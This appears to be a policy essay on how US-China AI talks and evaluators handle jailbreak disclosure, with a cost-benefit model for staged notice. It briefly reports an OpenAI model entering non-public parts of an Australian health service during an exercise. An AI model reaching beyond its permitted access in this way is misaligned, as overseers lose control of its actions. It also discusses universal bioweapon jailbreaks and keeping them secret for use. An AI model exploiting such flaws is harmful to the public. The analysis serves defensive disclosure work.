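AI companies also have a weaker incentive to fix flaws than Soviet leaders had, who badly wanted to prevent a rogue officer from launching a missile. A company loses much less if a stranger uses its model to hurt someone abroad, so it may ignore a report that a government in the same position would welcome.

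A government can also find and modify the few devices that weapon locks protect, but nobody can track down every copy of an open-weight model.

Safety methods resemble the locks more closely. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that states could share a reliable way to prevent AI systems from copying and improving themselves without human approval, provided it revealed nothing sensitive. Both countries would benefit, and the method would not show anyone how to attack an American model.

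### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

American and Chinese researchers have worked together much more than their governments have. Bucknall and colleagues found that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the country where American AI safety researchers had the most foreign co-authors. It has stayed ahead since, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. The two governments met in Geneva in May 2024 specifically to discuss AI. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

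The present talks began as part of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the two countries held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation system. That may explain why Bessent, a finance official, has been the main American voice on the subject.

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September, their governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese announcement has "artificial intelligence". The governments also promised another exchange, "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one, as quoted in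 *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

The commitments were modest. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, 2026). The Chinese statement was one page long and light on details, according to ABC News (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

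Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen and discussed AI. Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks and said AI must always remain under human control (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention this agreement, which goes further than the 2024 one on nuclear weapons.

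It is unclear whether officials also held the separate AI exchange planned for November. The governments had not announced a date for it two days before the leaders met, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither the Chinese account nor Bessent's reported remarks mention a separate session or progress on the incident channel.

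### Would the channel carry reports of flaws?

Nothing published about the channel mentions jailbreaks or other model vulnerabilities. Bessent described it as a way for either government to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models. Someone who reports a jailbreak, however, is usually telling the other side about a flaw in that side's model, and may do so before any incident has occurred.

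The public also does not know who will staff the channel, what will count as a serious incident, or what a government should do after an alert. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that, without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical event for an attack. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. If a model did the same to a Chinese ministry, a quick explanation from Washington could keep Beijing from mistaking it for an attack.

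The dialogue has more scope for discussing flaws than the channel. Bessent expected the dialogue to cover best practices for testing advanced models before release, which could include how to report a jailbreak that testers find. But the Chinese public summary did not list testing, and Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations among the harder things for rivals to share.

China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, called more broadly for sharing information about AI safety risks and threats. Chinese officials would bring practical experience to such a system, because all three of the country's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting as of early 2025, according to RAND. China's foreign ministry has said it is willing to continue the dialogue with the United States but wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's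 *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A UN system could include the many other countries that use both nations' models, but agreeing on its rules would probably take longer.

OpenAI came closest to proposing a channel for sharing flaws. Shortly before the September summit, it called on governments worldwide and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure ways to share "emerging vulnerabilities and threats", according to ABC News. OpenAI did not single out jailbreaks or propose a specific arrangement with China.

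EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said cooperation might begin with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though distrust could hinder it. Washington and Beijing could start by sharing alerts about universal jailbreaks that get models to give serious help with biological weapons. An alert would name the model and version, the type of harm and the success rate. The finder could send the working jailbreak to the developer directly or through CERT/CC, so that fewer officials in either country would see it.

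Sending every flaw through the governments would be a mistake, because going through diplomats would be slower than emailing the developer, and an intelligence agency could object before the warning left the country. A government channel would be most useful when a company ignores a serious report, because the company's own government can pressure it in ways a foreign finder can't. Trump and Xi will have an early chance to decide whether such a report would qualify for the channel when they meet again in Miami, as they are due to do in mid-December.

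## How could a finder choose between disclosing, delaying and keeping quiet?

When a jailbreak works on both Chinese and American models, an American finder will often do the most good by warning the American developers first and the Chinese developer a few weeks later. Telling them all on the same day can be better if the American developers can fix their models quickly. Keeping quiet makes sense mainly when the finder is a government that can use the jailbreak, or when a fix would reach hardly anyone. A simple calculation shows why, using made-up numbers that a finder would have to replace with real estimates.

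### What evaluators promise to do

Transluce, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, generally tells developers about a new security vulnerability before it tells the public, according to its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026). If the system is already in public use, Transluce generally publishes within 60 days of telling the developer. It waits longer only if both sides agree and the developer is trying in good faith to fix the flaw. If the flaw may also affect other models, Transluce may tell their developers and the companies that host them.

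The 60-day rule covers universal jailbreaks and weaknesses that let people get serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. For most other faults in a model's behaviour, such as flattery or manipulation, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer first.

Transluce makes some exceptions. It may hold back details that would mainly help attackers, especially if nobody can repair the flaw, as with open-weight models. It may also skip the private warning if a developer has no reasonable disclosure policy that protects finders, or has a pattern of retaliating against researchers.

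In the opening case, Transluce would probably write to the Chinese company and could also write to the two American ones. Its policy doesn't distinguish between countries or set an order for contacting developers. The exception for uncooperative developers could matter more, since Piao and colleagues found no disclosure policy at 36% of AI vendors. Not warning these vendors gives them a reason to adopt a policy, but it also exposes people who had no say in the decision.

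Other testers make different promises. SplxAI, a company that attacks AI systems to test them, considers it a duty to share attack information with affected parties. Under its *Responsible disclosure policy*, it first tries to arrange encrypted email. If the developer does not respond within seven days, SplxAI sends an unencrypted description of the flaw. That is reasonable for a minor bug, but for a universal jailbreak it would be safer to send only a request for a secure contact. Failure-First, a research project, is more cautious about publication. Under *Our Commitment*, it tells the developer first, then publishes general patterns without working attacks.

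The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of testers, also has a common standard, AEF-1, which requires evaluators to publish a disclosure policy and follow it. Transluce's *Governance* page dates the standard to December 2025 and lists Transluce as the forum's founder and chair.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticised the AEF-1 standard's rules on conflicts of interest. Evaluators must state whether their staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but this check misses recent jobs and pending job offers. AEF-1 also does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling the evaluator, as it does the developer under test, although evaluators must disclose a competitor's ownership stake.

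These gaps matter if an evaluator gives American developers a head start. Someone who hopes to work for one of those developers has a private reason to favour it. An evaluator could ease this concern by publishing the date it told each company.

Confidentiality terms can also limit what an evaluator shares. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR. METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. The assessment was about the speed of research, not jailbreaks, but if a tester found a jailbreak under similar terms, a Chinese developer with the same flaw might learn only that something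 had been redacted.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose the tester in the opening case is deciding when to tell the Chinese company. The benefit of a report is the misuse that an earlier repair prevents:

benefit = *f* × *h* × (*T* − *t*)

Here *f* is the chance that the company repairs the flaw, *h* is the harm from misuse each month, *T* is the number of months the flaw would otherwise stay open, and *t* is the number of months the repair takes.

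The report also creates a risk, because someone who receives it could use the jailbreak on other models:

cost = *q* × (1 − *s*) × *L*

In this formula, *q* is the chance that someone uses the report to attack other models, *L* is the loss if they do, and *s* is the share of that risk that the other developers have already removed. Harm and loss can be measured in any unit, as long as both use the same one.

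For the illustration, let *f* = 0.8, *h* = 10, *T* = 12, *t* = 1, *q* = 0.5 and *L* = 200. Suppose also that the American developers can close 90% of their exposure in a month.

| Choice | Benefit | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the Chinese company at once | 0.8 × 10 × 11 = 88 | 0.5 × 1 × 200 = 100 | −12 |
| Tell the American developers first and the Chinese company a month later | 0.8 × 10 × 10 = 80 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 200 = 10 | 70 |
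| Same delay, but the model is open-weight and *f* = 0.1 | 0.1 × 10 × 10 = 10 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 200 = 10 | 0 |

A net value of zero means the report does no more good than silence. Waiting a month gives up 8 units of benefit and avoids 90 units of harm, so the delay is worthwhile. For the open-weight model, *f* is lower because downloaded copies stay unrepaired. The tester could raise it by also warning companies that host the model. If their filters brought *f* up to 0.3, the delayed report would have a net value of 20.

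The same numbers are a reason to keep the delay short. Each further month adds 8 units of harm, so a second month is worthwhile only if the American developers use it to close at least another 8% of the original exposure. They have only 10% left to close, and the last part is likely to be the hardest.

### When secrecy is worth more

An intelligence agency might prefer to keep the jailbreak and use it. If the secret is worth *v* a month and has a constant monthly rate of loss *k*, its expected value over *T* months is:

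value of retention = *v* × (1 − e^(−*kT*)) / *k*

The finder can lose the secret if someone else finds the flaw, steals it or repairs it. With *k* = 0.1, the secret has about a 30% chance of lasting the full year, and keeping it is worth about 7 times *v*. That exceeds the delayed report's value of 70 only if *v* is more than about 10, which means the secret would have to be worth about as much each month as all the harm from misuse.

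Faster rediscovery makes secrecy harder to justify. If the agency lost only 12.7% of its secrets in a year, the overall rate Herr and colleagues found for software flaws, *v* would need to exceed only about 6. With *k* = 0.3, it would need to exceed about 22. Anthropic reported in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it was already seeing more rediscovery of software flaws and no longer expected them to stay private for 90 days. Nobody has measured the rediscovery rate for jailbreaks.

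For most private finders, *v* is close to zero. An academic who stays silent about the hosted model gives up a report worth 70 and gains nothing. For the open-weight model, the delayed report is also worth nothing, so even a small intelligence value would favour keeping quiet.

An agency could also warn only the American developers and keep using the jailbreak on the Chinese model, though the added risk of a leak would raise *k*.

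### Which guesses matter most

Most of these inputs are hard to estimate. The table changes one at a time and shows the net value of each plan.

| Change | Tell the Chinese company at once | American developers first |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12 | 70 |
| Chance of repair halved (*f* = 0.4) | −56 | 30 |
| Monthly harm halved (*h* = 5) | −56 | 30 |
| Time open halved (*T* = 6) | −60 | 22 |
| Repair time doubled (*t* = 2) | −20 | 62 |
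| Chance of reuse halved (*q* = 0.25), or loss halved (*L* = 100) | 38 | 75 |
| Exposure already closed halved (*s* = 0.45) | −12 | 25 |

Halving either *q* or *L* reverses the case against telling the Chinese company at once. The delayed plan has a positive value in every row. That value depends most on how long the flaw would otherwise stay open and how much of their exposure the American developers have removed. The tester can at least check the second by trying the jailbreak on the American models again before writing to the Chinese company.

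The chance of repair, *f*, is the weakest guess, because there is little evidence that Chinese developers repair jailbreaks after a private report. The value of 0.8 may be much too high. A delayed report still does some good if *f* is above 0.1, but an immediate one does so only if *f* is above about 0.91.

Delay isn't useful when the report adds little danger. With the other numbers unchanged, the tester should write to the Chinese company at once if *q* is below about 4%. It would be that low for a jailbreak that works on no other model, and probably for one that is already public.

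The danger also depends on which American models are affected. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated the cost of jailbreaking four leading American models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It estimated the cost at under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

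A leaked report adds little harm if anyone can already break the model for $300, so *L* is small. A jailbreak found on a weakly protected Chinese model is less likely to work on Fable 5, which lowers *q*, but if it works, *L* is much larger. The tester should therefore estimate the expected harm for each model separately and add the results.

There is some evidence that *h* is above zero. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attack planning. But one group's training does not show how much harm a particular Chinese model causes each month.

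### What the calculation leaves out

Disclosure depends on trust, which the formula leaves out. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that even when AI finds flaws quickly, disclosure still needs a process that people run and trust. A Chinese developer that learns a report was held back for a month may ignore the next one, which would lower *f* in later cases. If it received prompt and useful reports, it might report flaws that its own researchers find in American models.

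For the hosted model, immediate notice is worth 82 less than delayed notice, equivalent to about eight months of misuse, so the goodwill would have to be large to change the choice. For the open-weight model, the delayed report is worth zero, so a little goodwill is enough to favour sending it.

Chinese finders could also copy the American practice. If a researcher in Beijing warned Chinese developers first, OpenAI would hear about the jailbreak a month late. Suppose misuse of OpenAI's more capable model caused 20 units of harm a month. If OpenAI had the same 80% chance of fixing the jailbreak, the delay would add 16 units of expected harm, twice as much as the American tester's delay.

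The formula uses averages, so it treats a certain loss of 200 the same as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 200,000. Many people would consider the second much worse if the loss came from a biological attack. That concern applies to both sides of the comparison, because an unrepaired Chinese model could also help someone carry out such an attack.

The tester's legal position is missing too. A private report to Z.ai may need an export licence, however favourable the numbers are.

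### Four ways to reduce the risk

Staged notice, the plan in the example, means telling developers in a set order. In software, the maker of the flawed product can decide that order. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a five-stage OpenAI plan for flaws that AI finds, in which a project's maintainers choose who learns first. When a jailbreak works on several developers' models, no single company has that role, so the finder or a coordinator has to choose.

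The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could speed up the American stage of disclosure. It has arranged for its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to share information about jailbreaks and defences. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public to know how much the members use this arrangement.

The main objection to staged notice is that it treats foreign users as less important. In the example, the month's delay allows 8 units of harm that an immediate report would have prevented, and much of it could fall on people in China. A tester can partly answer this by first warning the developer whose model gives the most dangerous help when jailbroken, whatever the developer's nationality. Under this rule, even a tester in Beijing would currently warn American developers first in most cases. A tester who would not warn DeepSeek first if it had the more capable model is simply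 favouring Americans.

The American developers could also send the Chinese company a repair with the report. Anthropic's early proposal for reporting between developers covered both risks and ways to reduce them. If the repair raised *f* from 0.8 to 0.9, it would add 10 units, slightly more than the delay had lost. The Chinese company would also need its own period before publication. If a single 60-day limit started with the first notice, the company would have only half as long as the Americans.

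The tester could also send fewer details. Suppose leaving out the working prompt cuts *q* to 0.1 but also cuts *f* to 0.4. An immediate report is then worth 44 − 20 = 24. This is better than sending everything at once, but it does much less good than staged notice. A developer that cannot reproduce a jailbreak may also dismiss it.

Transluce tries to give the developer specific, reproducible examples of an attack, but may withhold others to check whether the fix works more broadly. This is a better compromise when the jailbreak has many variants, but it does not protect other models from the examples the developer receives.

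Simultaneous notice means telling every developer at the same time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose it for their independent body, with a limited embargo. All the developers would begin repairs on the same day, so the American models would be exposed only until their repairs were ready. Suppose a quarter of a possible loss of 100 would come in that period, and the repairs would then prevent 90% of the rest. The loss would be 25 + 7.5 = 32.5, and the net value would be 55.5.

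In the example, simultaneous notice would be better than a month's delay if less than about 9% of the loss came before the American repairs. That seems possible if developers can block the known attack within a day or two. But the slowest American developer stays exposed while more people know the jailbreak, and a small developer may need weeks to make a repair that a larger one finishes in a day.

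The tester could also give the problem to an intermediary such as CERT/CC. This does not by itself make the jailbreak less dangerous, because the Chinese company still receives it. But the intermediary can manage the order in which parties are notified and keep records that outsiders can check. It can also keep the tester's name from the developer if the tester wants to stay anonymous. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that AI providers accept anonymous reports and let the finder stay in contact during the repair.

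An intermediary takes time, and both governments and developers may doubt its neutrality. If it added two weeks to the staged plan, the loss from delay would grow by 4 units. Raising the chance of repair from 80% to about 84% would offset that, and an intermediary could plausibly do so if the company would otherwise ignore a stranger. A finder who already has a good contact at the company has less to gain, and could write directly and bring in an intermediary only if the company does not reply.
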